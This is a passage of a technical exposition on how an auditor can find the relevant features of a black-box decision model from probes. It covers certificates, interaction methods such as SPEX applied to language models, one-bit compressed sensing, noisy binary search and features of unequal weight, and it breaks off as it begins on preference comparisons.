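Parities are hard to find because the probes are coin tosses. *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (2017) describes a method that starts from one application and changes each statement with probability only 1/(3k), or 1 in 15 for the loan model. A statement is sensitive if changing it alone would reverse the answer. When a probe changes an idle statement, the answer stays the same at least 71% of the time, because that is how often none of the five relevant statements changes. When a probe changes a sensitive statement, the answer can stay the same only if another relevant statement also changes, which happens at most 24% of the time.

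On the order of k log n probes are enough to tell the two kinds apart. A parity requires only one starting application, because every relevant statement is sensitive in every application. A rough calculation gives about 500 noiseless probes for the loan model. The search now works with noisy answers too. If a judge gets one answer in ten wrong, the two percentages become at least 67% and at most 29%, and they are still easy to distinguish with more probes.

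For other juntas, a relevant statement may be sensitive in only a few applications. The method then repeats the search from about 2^k log k random starting applications, where 2^k is the number of possible settings of the relevant features. Its computing time is polynomial in n and 2^k, compared with n^(0.6k) for the best method that relies on coin-toss probes. Parities are therefore little problem for an auditor who can choose the probes when k is small.

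### Explaining one decision

An applicant who was turned down may only want to know what determined that one decision. A *certificate* for an input is a set of features such that every input with the same values for those features gets the same answer from the model. Under the three-out-of-five rule, any three of the relevant statements that are "yes" certify an approval, so a certificate can be smaller than the support. For a parity, every certificate must contain the whole support.

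Let C be the smallest number such that every input has a certificate of at most C features. For the three-out-of-five rule, C is 3. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) asked in *The Query Complexity of Certification* how many noiseless probes it takes to find a certificate of size C. The table lists their results in order of growth.

| Model and probes | Probes that are enough | Probes that any method needs |
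|---|---|---|
| Monotone, changing one feature at a time | n | n |
| Monotone, any chosen probes | C⁸ log n | C log n |
| Any model, chosen probes | 2^C × C log n | 2^C + C log n |
| Monotone, coin-toss probes | 2^C × C log n | 2^C + C log n |

The first row covers any method that starts from the applicant's own form and makes each new probe by changing one feature of an earlier probe. Blanc and colleagues show that if a single statement out of a thousand decides the outcome, an auditor using 100 such probes identifies that statement with a probability of at most 10%.

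The bound of C log n comes from counting possible certificates, just as the minimum of 43 probes came from counting supports. For a certificate of three statements out of a thousand, it is 28 probes. The bound in the second row was far above this because of its factor C⁸. For C = 3 that factor is 6,561, so the second row's bound exceeds the thousand probes of the simple method.

### An optimal search for monotone models

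Within months, *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) removed the extra factors. Its algorithm needs at most about C × (log n + 1) probes, or 33 for the loan model under the three-out-of-five rule.

Take an applicant who answers "yes" to all thousand statements and passes. Suppose the relevant ones are numbers 120, 340, 505, 710 and 930.

1. Find the shortest initial stretch of the form that passes when every later statement is "no". It ends at 505, the third relevant statement. Put 505 in the certificate and discard everything after it.
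2. Keep 505 at "yes" and again find the shortest initial stretch that passes. It ends at 340. Put 340 in the certificate and discard everything between it and 505.
3. Repeat the search with both kept at "yes". It ends at 120.

Statements 120, 340 and 505 now pass on their own, so the search stops. Each round takes about ten probes because the auditor can find the end of the stretch by repeated halving.

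Monotonicity helps in three ways. It makes the halving valid, since a stretch that passes still passes when the auditor adds more yeses. It also lets the auditor check a certificate for an approval with one probe, by setting every other statement to "no". If that application passes, so does any other that contains the certificate. Finally, it guarantees that a certificate from which no feature can be dropped has at most C features.

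The search finds enough features to explain the decision, but not the whole support, because it never reaches features 710 and 930. Running it again from the end of the form would find 505, 710 and 930, bringing the total in this example to about 66 probes for all five features. The DD decoder needed 90 for the list of five requirements, but here the auditor has to wait for each answer before choosing the next probe. A single wrong answer from a judge can also send the search to the wrong part of the form.

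The guarantee is for size C, which may be larger than the applicant's smallest certificate. Gupta and Manoj show that finding the smallest one can take impractically many probes, even for a monotone model. Suppose the model rejects every form with fewer than five yeses and accepts every form with more than five. Among forms with exactly five, it accepts only one secret combination. For an applicant with a thousand yeses, that combination is the smallest certificate, and a better than even chance of finding it takes about 4 trillion probes.

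### When the model is not monotone

For arbitrary models, the number of probes must grow like 2^C. Blanc and colleagues prove this with a model that accepts only applications matching a secret pattern of "yes" and "no" on C statements. A probe matches with probability 1/2^C, and until one does, the auditor learns almost nothing. This growth matters little when C is 5. By their formula, about 1,030 coin-toss probes are then enough to certify any answer of any such model on a thousand statements with 95% probability, but the method has to go through all 8 trillion candidate sets. When C is 20, the term 2^C alone is about a million.

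Removing features one at a time can also leave an auditor with a certificate far larger than necessary. *Certification with an NP oracle* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes models in which C is of order log n, but some certificates have order n features and stop being certificates if any one feature is removed. Even with a full description of the model, no fast method can find small certificates for every model unless P equals NP.

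Auditors can avoid much of this difficulty by accepting a small risk of error. In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) look for a set of features such that holding them fixed leaves the answer unchanged in all but a fraction ε of cases when the other features vary randomly. Their algorithm repeatedly fixes the feature that most stabilizes the answer against random changes in the rest. It works for any model, and the number of probes is polynomial in n, 1/ε and the average size of the smallest exact certificates.

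The guarantee covers most, but not all, forms filled in by coin toss. Real applications look quite different, so it may not cover a particular applicant. Still, existing methods often have no such guarantee. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced approximate certificates into machine learning in 2018 under the name "anchors", along with a greedy search to find them. Blanc and colleagues point out that this search can return nearly all the features when two would be enough.

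### Writing a model as a sum of combinations

A certificate doesn't show how its features work together. Interaction methods are meant to measure this by giving each combination a weight. A standard example is the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". In *Learning to Understand*, the language model BERT gives it a sentiment score of +0.98, which falls to −0.96 without the word "never".

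Consider only the words "never" and "fails", and suppose the scores are as follows.

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 |
| Only "never" | −0.4 |
| Only "fails" | −0.8 |
| Neither | 0.8 |

Write a = +1 if the mask keeps "never" and a = −1 if it removes it, and define b in the same way for "fails". Then all four scores follow from

score = 0.1 + 0.1a − 0.1b + 0.7ab.

The product ab is +1 when the mask treats both words alike and −1 otherwise, so it is the parity of the two features. A method limited to single words finds the weights 0.1 and −0.1, which account for 4% of the variance in the scores, while the product accounts for the other 96%.

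Any output can be written as a weighted sum of parities, and the list of weights is called its *Fourier transform*. There are 2^n possible combinations of n features, but if only a few have large weights, sparse Fourier methods may let an auditor find those without examining the rest.

The *Möbius transform* uses different building blocks, in which a combination contributes only when the mask keeps all of its words. In the example, the score starts at 0.8, "never" contributes −1.2, "fails" contributes −1.6, and the two together contribute a further +2.8. This is perhaps easier to read, since each word's own contribution is negative and the pair's is positive.

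### Finding the few combinations that matter

The algorithm in *Learning to Understand* sends a batch of structured masks and uses the answers to compute a set of totals. Each total is the sum of the weights in one known group of combinations. If few weights are large, many groups contain just one large weight. To identify the combination it belongs to, the algorithm repeats the batch with certain features removed from every mask. As in a group test, the total drops to zero if the combination includes any of those features and stays the same otherwise. The algorithm then subtracts this weight from the totals of other batches, which may leave a single large weight there too.

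If K combinations of at most t features have non-zero weights, the method needs on the order of K t log n graded answers. The proof assumes that the combinations are scattered at random, which is probably false for language, because words that matter in a pair tend to matter in larger groups too. The tests on real models had only about 20 features. On sentiment and breast cancer diagnosis, the method predicted the outputs better than single-feature methods using the same number of terms. On multiple-choice reading questions there was little difference, probably because one sentence usually contained the whole answer.

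Several of the same researchers later reported that this algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius transform amplifies noise. Their next method, SPEX (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), uses the Fourier transform instead, and they tested it on up to about 2,000 features. With this transform, flipping a chosen set of features in every mask of a batch reverses the sign of a combination's weight if the combination contains an odd number of those features. SPEX takes these sets from an error-correcting code, which is designed to recover messages sent through a noisy channel, so it can identify the combination from the signs even if some of them are wrong.

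Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with LIME and other methods on three tasks. DistilBERT, a small language model, classified film reviews by sentiment, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions from two reading benchmarks, DROP and HotpotQA. The features were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two tasks. Each explanation used 16,000 to 43,000 masks, depending on input length. The score in the table, *faithfulness*, is the share of the variance in the model's output that the explanation predicts on new random masks.

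| Task | Features | SPEX | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Sentiment | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Combinations matter in these tasks, most of all in short passages where the answer depends on several sentences, as HotpotQA is designed to require. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way combination was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. SPEX's advantage over LIME is smaller for the longest inputs. For the longest reviews, SPEX used about 80 combinations on average, fewer than the number of words.

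A modified trolley problem gave a small check on whether the combinations are real. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the people, and the Llama model chose the right answer only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative weights to many words in an unimportant closing sentence about not having stretched, and found a strong three-word combination there. Removing the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

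### Low faithfulness does not mean missed features

A linear method can find the relevant features even if it predicts the output rather poorly. For example, the three-out-of-five rule can be written as a sum of parities, with a weight of 3/8 on each of the five statements, −1/8 on each of the ten triples, and 3/8 on all five together. The single statements account for 45/64 of the variance, so no linear explanation can score above 0.70, but the correlation method still finds all five statements from 220 coin-toss probes. LIME's scores of around 0.6 on long reviews are therefore not evidence that it overlooked important words.

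The example also shows what SPEX would lose with one-bit answers. Five weights describe the underlying score, which is a plain sum, but the decision needs 16. Kang and colleagues avoided this loss by using graded answers throughout. They used either the number the model assigns to the positive class before turning it into a probability, or a measure of how likely the model is to produce its original answer.

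### Building on smaller combinations

Tens of thousands of masks per explanation is a lot to run through a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number in *ProxySPEX* by using a regularity in the combinations. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they took the combinations with the largest weights and left out one feature at a time. More than 80% of the smaller combinations were also among those with the largest weights.

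ProxySPEX queries the model with random masks and fits a series of small decision trees to the graded answers, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Such trees suit this structure because they build up combinations one feature at a time. ProxySPEX then extracts the combinations' weights from the trees, and about 200 combinations are enough to preserve nearly all the faithfulness.

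Butler and colleagues used between 2n log n and 8n log n masks, or roughly 4,900 to 19,700 for a 300-word review. On the sentiment and captioning tasks, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth as many masks. Across four tasks, it was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the lasso, which stopped improving as the number of masks grew. Removing the features ProxySPEX ranked highest changed the output over 20% more than removing those the lasso ranked highest. ProxySPEX was three to five times as fast as SPEX, including the time to fit the trees.

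This regularity also helps simpler methods. In the two tasks, nearly every strong combination could be built from a single strong feature by adding one feature at a time, with every intermediate combination also strong. Such a combination therefore has at least one feature with an effect of its own. The correlation method can detect that feature, and the auditor can then split the probes on it to search for the others. Parities without such a starting point seem to be rare in these tasks, though two tasks are a small sample and the combinations examined were ones SPEX had found.

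ProxySPEX does badly where the regularity is missing. Butler and colleagues tested it on an artificial output made up of ten random five-feature parities with no smaller combinations among them, and the trees fit that output poorly. An auditor who suspects that kind of rule would do better with SPEX, or with probes that change only a few features of one application at a time.

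## Which probes the auditor sends, and whether answers guide the next one

Mazumdar and Sangwan prove their guarantee for Gaussian probes that the auditor fixes in advance. Real auditors can usually only switch a statement between "yes" and "no" or blank it out, but they can look at each answer before choosing the next probe. When the weights are equal, using yes/no values takes almost no more probes than using Gaussian ones. Blanking statements out can take many more. Choosing each probe based on earlier answers saves many probes when noise is low, but few or none when it is high.

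### Coin tosses instead of Gaussian numbers

With equal weights, a small change to the proof by Mazumdar and Sangwan makes it work for coin-toss probes. All k relevant features play the same role, so each has the same expected product with the answer. Together these products add up to the answer times the score, which without noise is |s|. The expected correlation is therefore

c = (mean of |s|) / k.

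For the loan model, the mean of |s| is 1.875 and c is 0.375, as before. For larger k, c approaches the Gaussian value. The rest of the proof compares tallies one pair at a time, which also works for ±1 values. Therefore, order k log n coin-toss probes are enough without noise, and order (k + σ²) log n are enough with noise.

This argument fails when the weights differ. *Universal 1-Bit Compressive Sensing for Bounded Dynamic Range Signals* (Bansal, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three features. The first has weight 2, and either the second or the third has weight 1. The first feature alone decides the answer to all eight yes/no probes, so no number of these noiseless probes can show which of the other two matters. Gaussian probes avoid this because the first feature's value is sometimes close to zero, which lets the weaker feature decide. Blanking out the first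 feature has the same effect.

Noise can also help here. If σ² = 1 and the first feature is "yes", the application passes 99.9% of the time when the weaker relevant feature is "yes" and 84% of the time when it is "no". With enough probes, the auditor can detect that difference.

Ai, Lapanowski and colleagues (2012), in *One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements*, show that such failures require one weight to dominate. After scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1, they bound the squared error of the estimate by a constant times

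√(largest weight) + √(k log(n/k) / m).

More probes shrink the bound's second term but not its first. With 100 equal weights, each weight is 0.1 and the first term is 0.32. Replacing one relevant feature with an idle one changes the squared distance by only 0.02, so the bound cannot guarantee finding the exact set of relevant features.

### Masks that only remove

Suppose an application has "yes" for all five relevant statements, and a blank adds nothing to the score. A masked application then scores between 0 and 5, depending on how many of the five the mask keeps. If the threshold is zero and there is no noise, the model never rejects a masked application, and the auditor learns nothing.

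With σ² = 5, masks that keep each statement with probability one half pass 84% of the time. By the same Gaussian approximation, the correlation method then needs about 3,200 probes, compared with 480 when the auditor switches statements between "yes" and "no". Masking needs more probes partly because blanking a statement moves the score half as far as reversing it, which makes the noise variance four times as large relative to the signal variance. The average masked application also scores well above the threshold, so most probes pass.

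The auditor can easily improve on this by subtracting the average answer from every answer before computing the tallies. Otherwise, when nearly all answers are passes, a feature gets a high tally just because the random masks happened to keep it often. The correction reduces the number of probes from 3,200 to about 1,700 in this example, and from nearly 8,000 to fewer than 1,000 for the list of five requirements with coin-toss masks.

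The next table shows how the number of probes grows as the threshold is crossed less often. If the threshold is t standard deviations of s + z away from the average score, the expected correlation falls by a factor of e^(t²/2), and without the correction the number of probes grows by a factor of e^(t²).

| Share of probes that pass | Bits per answer, at most | Relative number of probes, plain tallies | Relative number of probes, average subtracted |
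|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 15 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 220 | 8.9 |

The figures are the same when fails, rather than passes, are rare. Changing the share of features that a mask removes can often bring the pass rate closer to one half, as it did for the list of requirements. But if blanks are neutral and the threshold is zero, no share can bring the score below the threshold. The auditor then has to replace statements with their opposites or start from an application that only just passes.

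### Probes that touch few features

An auditor may prefer to change only a few features at a time, because a document with half its sentences missing looks unlike anything the model normally receives. Chaabouni and Gamarnik (2025), in *The Price of Sparsity*, calculate what this costs with graded answers. In their setting each probe gives Gaussian values to about d of the n features and sets the rest to zero, so it touches dk/n relevant features on average. If that average grows without limit as n does, and the support is a vanishing share of all features, exhaustive search needs about

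2k log(n/k) / log(dk/n)

probes. When every probe touches all features, the denominator is log k. The price of touching fewer is therefore a factor of log k / log(dk/n).

In the example with a million statements and 100 relevant ones, a probe that touches 100,000 statements includes about ten relevant ones. This doubles the number of probes from about 400 to 800. With 10,000 statements per probe, the average falls to one relevant statement, and 37% of the probes contain none and return only noise. The theorem no longer applies in this range, and earlier lower bounds that the paper cites rise steeply.

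These numbers apply to very large problems. The theorem's explicit condition also depends on the noise and the permitted share of errors. With σ² = 1 and 10% errors, it gives no guarantee for ten relevant statements per probe. Chaabouni and Gamarnik prove only that the share of wrong features approaches zero, whereas the matching lower bound is for finding the exact set of relevant features.

The second result covers probes that involve every feature when the analysis uses only a random share ψ of the feature values, as could happen when an auditor works from incomplete logs. If the support is a fixed share of all features and ψ is small, order n/ψ² graded answers are enough to find nearly all of it. Halving the recorded share quadruples this bound. The bound is much higher than for sparse probes because the unrecorded values still influenced the answers.

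### Binary search between a pass and a fail

An auditor who has one application that passes and another that fails can find a relevant feature in about log n further probes. Under the three-out-of-five rule, with the relevant statements again at positions 120, 340, 505, 710 and 930, an application with a thousand yeses passes and one with a thousand noes fails. The auditor can then change the first j statements to "no" and leave the rest at "yes".

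1. At j = 500, three relevant yeses remain and the application passes.
2. At j = 750, only one remains and it fails, so the answer changes somewhere between 500 and 750.
3. The next probes, at 625, 562, 531, 515 and 507, all fail.
4. The probe at 503 passes, the one at 505 fails and the one at 504 passes.

The applications for j = 504 and j = 505 differ only in statement 505 and receive different answers, so that statement must be relevant. The search took ten probes after the first two.

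The certificate search used the same kind of halving for monotone models, but halving the range between a passing probe and a failing one works for any noiseless model, because if the two ends of a range have different answers, so do the two ends of at least one of its halves.

Parities, on which the correlation method fails completely, therefore become easy. The auditor sends one random application, then others until the answer differs, which takes two more on average. The two applications with different answers differ in about 500 statements, and a binary search over those finds one that affects the answer in about nine probes. The auditor then holds that statement at its original value and repeats the procedure. Finding all five takes about 56 probes on average, compared with just over a thousand for solving linear equations. For other rules, random applications with different answers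 can be harder to find, especially when a feature matters in only a few settings of the others.

### Delta debugging

Programmers have a similar problem when a long input crashes a program and they want to know which part is responsible. Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt published a widely used solution, *delta debugging*, in 2002. It starts from an input that shows the behaviour and shrinks it.

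1. Divide the input into two parts and test each part alone. If one part still shows the behaviour, keep only that part and start again.
2. Otherwise, remove one part at a time and test what is left. If the behaviour persists, discard that part.
3. If every part is needed, divide each into two and go back to testing. Stop when the parts are single features and none can go.

In one experiment, the method reduced 896 lines of a web page that crashed a browser to the single line responsible. When a single feature causes the behaviour, the method needs at most about 2 log₂ n tests for n features, or about 20 for a thousand.

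The worst case is n² + 3n probes, which is about a million for the loan model. It occurs when the method can't discard anything until it is testing single features, and then discards only the last one it tries in each round. After each removal, it must test all the remaining features again, because one that was needed before may no longer be. In a monotone model, a needed feature stays needed, so the auditor can skip the repeated probes and needs at most a few thousand.

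Like the certificate search, delta debugging can stop before finding the whole support. Noise is a more serious problem, since one wrong answer can make the method permanently discard a relevant feature.

### How much adaptive probing can save

The counting argument also applies to adaptive probes, so the auditor still needs at least 43 answers for the loan model. *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery* notes that fixed Gaussian probes already achieve the order k log(n/k) when the noise is low enough. In that case, adaptive probing can reduce the number of one-bit answers by at most a constant factor.

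That factor is still useful. For the noiseless loan model, the correlation method needs 220 coin-toss probes, while the adaptive search for monotone models found all five features in about 66.

The same paper derives a bound for an auditor who already knows some of the relevant statements, which shows how little adaptivity can achieve under heavy noise. Suppose the auditor knows four of the five. The best probe sets two of them to "yes" and two to "no", so that the fifth decides whether the score is +1 or −1. At σ² = 50, the application then passes 56% or 44% of the time, and each answer carries at most 0.0091 bits. Finding the last statement among 996 requires almost 10 bits. Even with a 5% risk of error, that takes about 1,000 answers, whichever yes/no probes the auditor sends. The correlation method needs 2,800 to find all five without hints.

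Results for graded answers are similar. Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing*, proved that when the auditor can choose any weighted sums to measure but the answers are noisy, adaptive strategies, even those that take impractically long to compute, in general have only a minimal advantage over non-adaptive ones. This contradicted a common belief that choosing each measurement based on earlier results should do far better.

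*Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* (2012) describes a setting where adaptivity provably helps. The experimenter has a limited total precision to distribute over the measurements and can shift it towards promising places. *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery* conjectures that adaptivity changes the order of growth only under limits of this kind. An auditor of yes/no statements has no such total to distribute, so leaving an idle statement out of a probe doesn't make the others easier to detect.

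Unequal weights are another exception. According to Bansal and colleagues, adaptive one-bit methods can avoid the extra probes that fixed ones need when some weights are much larger than others.

### Binary search with unreliable answers

If a judge gets one answer in ten wrong, a plain binary search over a thousand statements, which takes ten questions, gets all ten answers right only 35% of the time. One remedy is to ask each question seven times and take the majority answer, which cuts the risk of any wrong step to below 3% but takes 70 probes.

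*Noisy binary search* uses fewer probes. Michael Horstein proposed the idea behind it in 1963 for sending messages over a noisy channel. The auditor keeps a probability for each position where the answer might change from pass to fail, and sends each probe to the point that splits the total probability in half. A fail raises the probability of the earlier positions and lowers that of the later ones. It rules none of them out, so the answers to further probes can correct an early mistake.

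If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, this search needs roughly

log n / (1 − h(p))

probes, where h is the entropy function. For a thousand statements that is about 19 probes at p = 10% and 84 at p = 30%, plus some extra for a high level of confidence. The errors have to be independent. If the same application always produces the same wrong answer, repeating it tells the auditor nothing new.

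In the threshold model, binary search loses its advantage as noise grows, because it finds features one at a time. The table compares binary search with the correlation method for the loan model. The binary search figures are rough estimates that assume the other relevant statements always balance each other and include no allowance for 95% confidence.

| Noise variance σ² | Correlation method, fixed coin-toss probes | Noisy binary search, one feature at a time |
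|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | 60 |
| 5 | 480 | 570 |
| 50 | 2,800 | 5,500 |

With heavy noise, the correlation method needs order σ² log n probes to find all the relevant features, while binary search needs that many for each one. This is because a coin-toss probe gives a little information about all five relevant statements, but a binary search step gives information about only one. An auditor could therefore first repeat a small batch of probes to estimate the noise, and use binary search only if the repeated answers nearly always agree.

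### One list of probes for every support

The correlation method's guarantee covers each support separately, whereas a *universal* list of probes has to identify every possible support. *Support Recovery in Universal One-bit Compressed Sensing* (2021) points out that universal lists are convenient for hardware because one set of measurements works for every signal. A regulator would need a universal list if firms could read the published probes and build a model whose support those probes fail to identify.

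Universal lists are longer because they must distinguish every pair of supports, so even unlikely failures matter. If two supports share four statements and differ in the fifth, a noiseless coin-toss probe distinguishes them only when the four shared statements balance and the other two have different values, which happens 19% of the time. A given support has 4,975 such rivals, and about 60 probes are enough for exhaustive search to rule out all wrong supports with 95% probability. Across all supports there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ such pairs, and telling every pair apart takes about 200 probes.

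For larger supports with equal weights, the features shared by two supports balance in a fraction of probes proportional to 1/√k, so each pair of supports needs on the order of √k probes for even one useful answer. The number of possible supports grows like 2^(k log(n/k)). Multiplying √k by the exponent k log(n/k) shows that a universal list needs on the order of k^(3/2) log(n/k) probes. Bansal and colleagues prove that random Gaussian or coin-toss lists need the factor k^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors, when k is somewhat below n^(2/3). A designed list might still do better, since the only lower bound for all designs is the counting bound.

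If the weights can take any values, the number of probes rises to about k² log(n/k). One heavy feature can then hide all the others, so each relevant feature needs a probe that touches it and none of the other k − 1. A probe that touches each feature with probability 1/k isolates a given relevant feature about once in ek attempts. Covering every possible set of k relevant features multiplies this by roughly k ln(n/k), giving about ek² ln(n/k) probes. That is about 360 for the loan model and 250,000 for the million-statement example. No design can do much better, since order k² log n / log k probes are necessary.

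An auditor who accepts a few errors needs far fewer probes. *Improved Support Recovery in Universal One-bit Compressed Sensing* (2022) proves that a universal list needs only on the order of (k/ε) log(n/k) probes if the auditor tolerates wrong and missing features up to a share ε of the support. With ε fixed at 10%, the factor k² becomes 10k. If ε falls below 1/k, the auditor can't accept even one error, and the bound returns to order k² log(n/k).

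### Decoding without checking every feature

The correlation method computes a tally for every feature, so its computing time is at least proportional to n. *Support Recovery in One-bit Compressed Sensing with Near-Optimal Measurements and Sublinear Time* describes two schemes whose computing time grows only with k and the logarithm of n. The universal scheme is easier to follow.

The auditor first sorts features into overlapping groups, so that every relevant feature is the only relevant one in at least one group. Each feature has a binary number. For each binary digit, the auditor separately tests the group members that have a 1 there and those that have a 0. If feature 5 (101) is the only relevant one in its group, the half with a 1 reacts for the first digit, the half with a 0 for the second, and the half with a 1 for the third, which together give the feature's number. If features 5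 and 6 (110) are both relevant and in the same group, both halves react for the second digit, which shows that the group contains more than one relevant feature.

Positive and negative weights can cancel and produce a false number, so a second set of probes checks every candidate. The universal scheme uses order k² log(n/k) log n probes, and decoding takes about k times as many steps as there are probes. *On Fast Decoding of High Dimensional Signals from One-Bit Measurements* (2016) gives an earlier scheme that needs order k³ log n probes, which is more when k exceeds log(n/k).

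The scheme for one support at a time arranges the features in a binary tree and discards whole branches that contain nothing relevant. It needs order k log k log n measurements, with a constant of 160 in the proof. Each measurement takes two pass/fail answers, one from a probe and one from its mirror image, to tell whether a score is exactly zero. For the loan model, that comes to about 37,000 answers, with a risk of failure below 5%. With five relevant features, the number of answers is smaller than the number of features only when there are more than about 59,000 features.

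Fast decoding helps little in an ordinary audit, where the tallies are already quick to compute. It matters more when the candidates are combinations of features, because even a thousand statements form about 166 million triples. The interaction methods described earlier, including SPEX, work the same way, by isolating one strong combination and reading off its members. The one-bit schemes can't yet do this reliably with a noisy model, because a single error can make a score of zero look like a reaction. The paper leaves noisy answers to future work.

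## Features of unequal weight and preference comparisons

Most of the counts so far assume that every statement in the support has a weight of 1. A real loan model might give a salaried job far more weight than five years with the same bank. The correlation method still works with unequal weights, but the number of probes depends on the weakest feature the auditor needs to find.

### The weakest feature sets the count

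With Gaussian probes, the earlier calculation needs only a small change. Let W be the sum of the squared weights, x₁² + … + xₙ². The score plus noise then has variance W + σ², and the expected correlation of feature j with the answer is

cⱼ = √(2/π) × xⱼ / √(W + σ²).

A feature with a tenth of the weight has a tenth of the correlation, while the random variation in its tally stays about the same. The rest of the proof by Mazumdar and Sangwan compares tallies one pair at a time, and the riskiest pairs now involve the weakest feature. Putting its correlation into the same bound gives

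m of order ((W + σ²) / x_min²) × log n,

where x_min is the smallest non-zero weight. If some weights are negative, the auditor ranks the tallies by absolute size. In the logistic model the correlations are also proportional to the weights, so weak features are just as costly there.

Suppose four of the five statements in the loan model have weight 1 and the fifth has weight 0.1. Without noise, W / x_min² is 4.01 / 0.01 = 401, compared with 5 when all the weights are 1, so the bound rises by a factor of about 80. The Gaussian approximation used earlier gives nearly 16,000 probes for 95% success, up from 240. This increase is a factor of about 65 rather than 80 because only one feature is now at risk of ranking below an idle one. About 185 probes are enough to find the four strong statements, and the rest are needed only to find the weak one.

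### Better ways to find a weak feature

When there is little noise, other methods need far fewer probes. Suppose the auditor knows the weights but not which statements they belong to. A set with an idle statement in place of the weak one predicts a different answer from the true set in 2.2% of Gaussian probes. After 435 noiseless probes, there is about a 5% chance that any of the 995 such sets still fits every answer, so exhaustive search needs about that many probes.

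A fast method can do the same here. By 435 probes, the tallies have almost certainly identified the four strong statements. That leaves 996 candidates for the fifth, and a computer can check each against the answers. The jump to 16,000 is therefore a weakness of the correlation method, not a computational gap. The jump also grows as the weak feature's weight shrinks. Halving the weight to 0.05 roughly doubles the number of probes needed for exhaustive search but quadruples it for the correlation method.

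Heavy noise removes this advantage. Scarlett and Cevher (2015) show that with unequal weights, the exact limit for heavy noise is πσ² ln n / x_min². At σ² = 50, a single weight of 0.1 raises the limit for the loan model from 1,085 probes to about 108,500 whatever method the auditor uses, which is more than most auditors could run for one minor statement.

Yes/no probes behave differently from Gaussian ones. If the four strong statements split two against two, the weak one determines the answer; otherwise the majority of the four does. Without noise, this is the same as the three-out-of-five rule, so the weak statement is as easy to find as the others. The table shows how quickly this stops being true as noise increases.

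| Noise variance σ² | Gaussian probes for 95% success | Coin-toss probes for 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | 220 |
| 0.01 | 16,000 | 370 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The low numbers also depend on the strong statements being able to balance each other. Five strong statements could not balance, so the weak statement would never affect the decision on any applicant, and noiseless yes/no probes could never reveal it, as in the earlier example of one dominant feature.

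### Good predictions without the full support

An auditor who mainly wants to predict decisions can often leave weak features out. In the example with four strong statements and one weak one, a rule that ignores the weak statement gives the wrong answer in only 1.6% of noiseless Gaussian probes. But on noiseless yes/no forms, the four strong statements tie 37.5% of the time. The rule's answer is then random, so it is wrong in about 19% of all cases. So whether a feature is negligible depends on the applications as well as its weight.

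Plan and Vershynin prove a guarantee for estimating the weights in which the smallest weight plays no part. Their method starts from the same tallies. It chooses the weights that maximise the sum of each weight times its tally, provided that the squared weights add up to at most 1 and the absolute weights to at most √k. Both limits keep the problem convex, so a computer can solve it quickly. After m Gaussian probes, the squared distance from the true weights, scaled to length 1, is at most of order

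√((1 + σ²/W) × k log(2n/k) / m).

The auditor learns only the relative sizes of the weights, because doubling all of them would leave every noiseless answer unchanged. Up to a constant factor, the error matches the best possible error with graded answers under the same assumptions.

Under this bound, halving the distance takes 16 times as many probes. The later analysis by Plan, Vershynin and Yudovina reduces that to four times as many. *Learning sparse generalized linear models with binary outcomes via iterative hard thresholding* (Matsumoto and Mazumdar, 2025) reduces it to about twice as many when there is very little noise.

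1. Predict every answer from the current weights.
2. For each wrong prediction, adjust the weights towards the correct answer, in proportion to the feature values in that probe.
3. Keep the k weights with the largest absolute values, set the rest to zero and rescale.

With enough probes for a final error of 0.1, the guaranteed error falls from an initial 2 to 0.45 after the first round, 0.21 after the second and 0.15 after the third. The next table shows how the number of probes needed to reach a distance of ε depends on noise, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here, the steepness β applies to weights scaled to length 1.

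| Noise level | Order of probes needed |
|---|---|
| Heavy (β below a constant) | k / (β²ε²) |
| Moderate (β up to about 1/ε) | k / (βε²) |
| Very light (β above about 1/ε) | k / ε |

For the logistic model, these orders match a known lower bound up to logarithmic factors, and Matsumoto and Mazumdar believe theirs is the first fast method to match it at every noise level. The auditor doesn't need to know how the chance of a pass depends on the score. But the proof requires Gaussian probes, and the example of tied yes/no forms shows why that matters.

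An accurate enough estimate also identifies the support. If the algorithm keeps k features and misses a relevant one, its error is at least that feature's share of the total length, x_min / √W. With ε set just below this value, the algorithm recovers the support exactly from order k√W / x_min noiseless probes, again without logarithmic factors. For equal weights this is order k^(3/2), more than the correlation method needs. But the count grows only in proportion to 1/x_min, as it does for exhaustive search, so the algorithm is the better choice when one weight is very small and there is little noise.

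Many models may have no clear line between weak features and idle ones. Scarlett and Cevher consider weights drawn at random from a bell curve, some of which are very close to zero. The weakest tenth of the features contributes only 0.05% of the variance in the score, and the weaker half about 7%. If the auditor can accept errors in a tenth of the support, on the order of k log(n/k) one-bit answers are enough for exhaustive search, provided the noise stays in proportion to the score. Finding most of the features seems a more sensible goal for most audits than finding all of them.

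### Comparing two responses

Many auditors of language models collect preferences instead of passes and fails. A judge sees two responses and picks one. The *Bradley–Terry model*, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each response a score and assumes that

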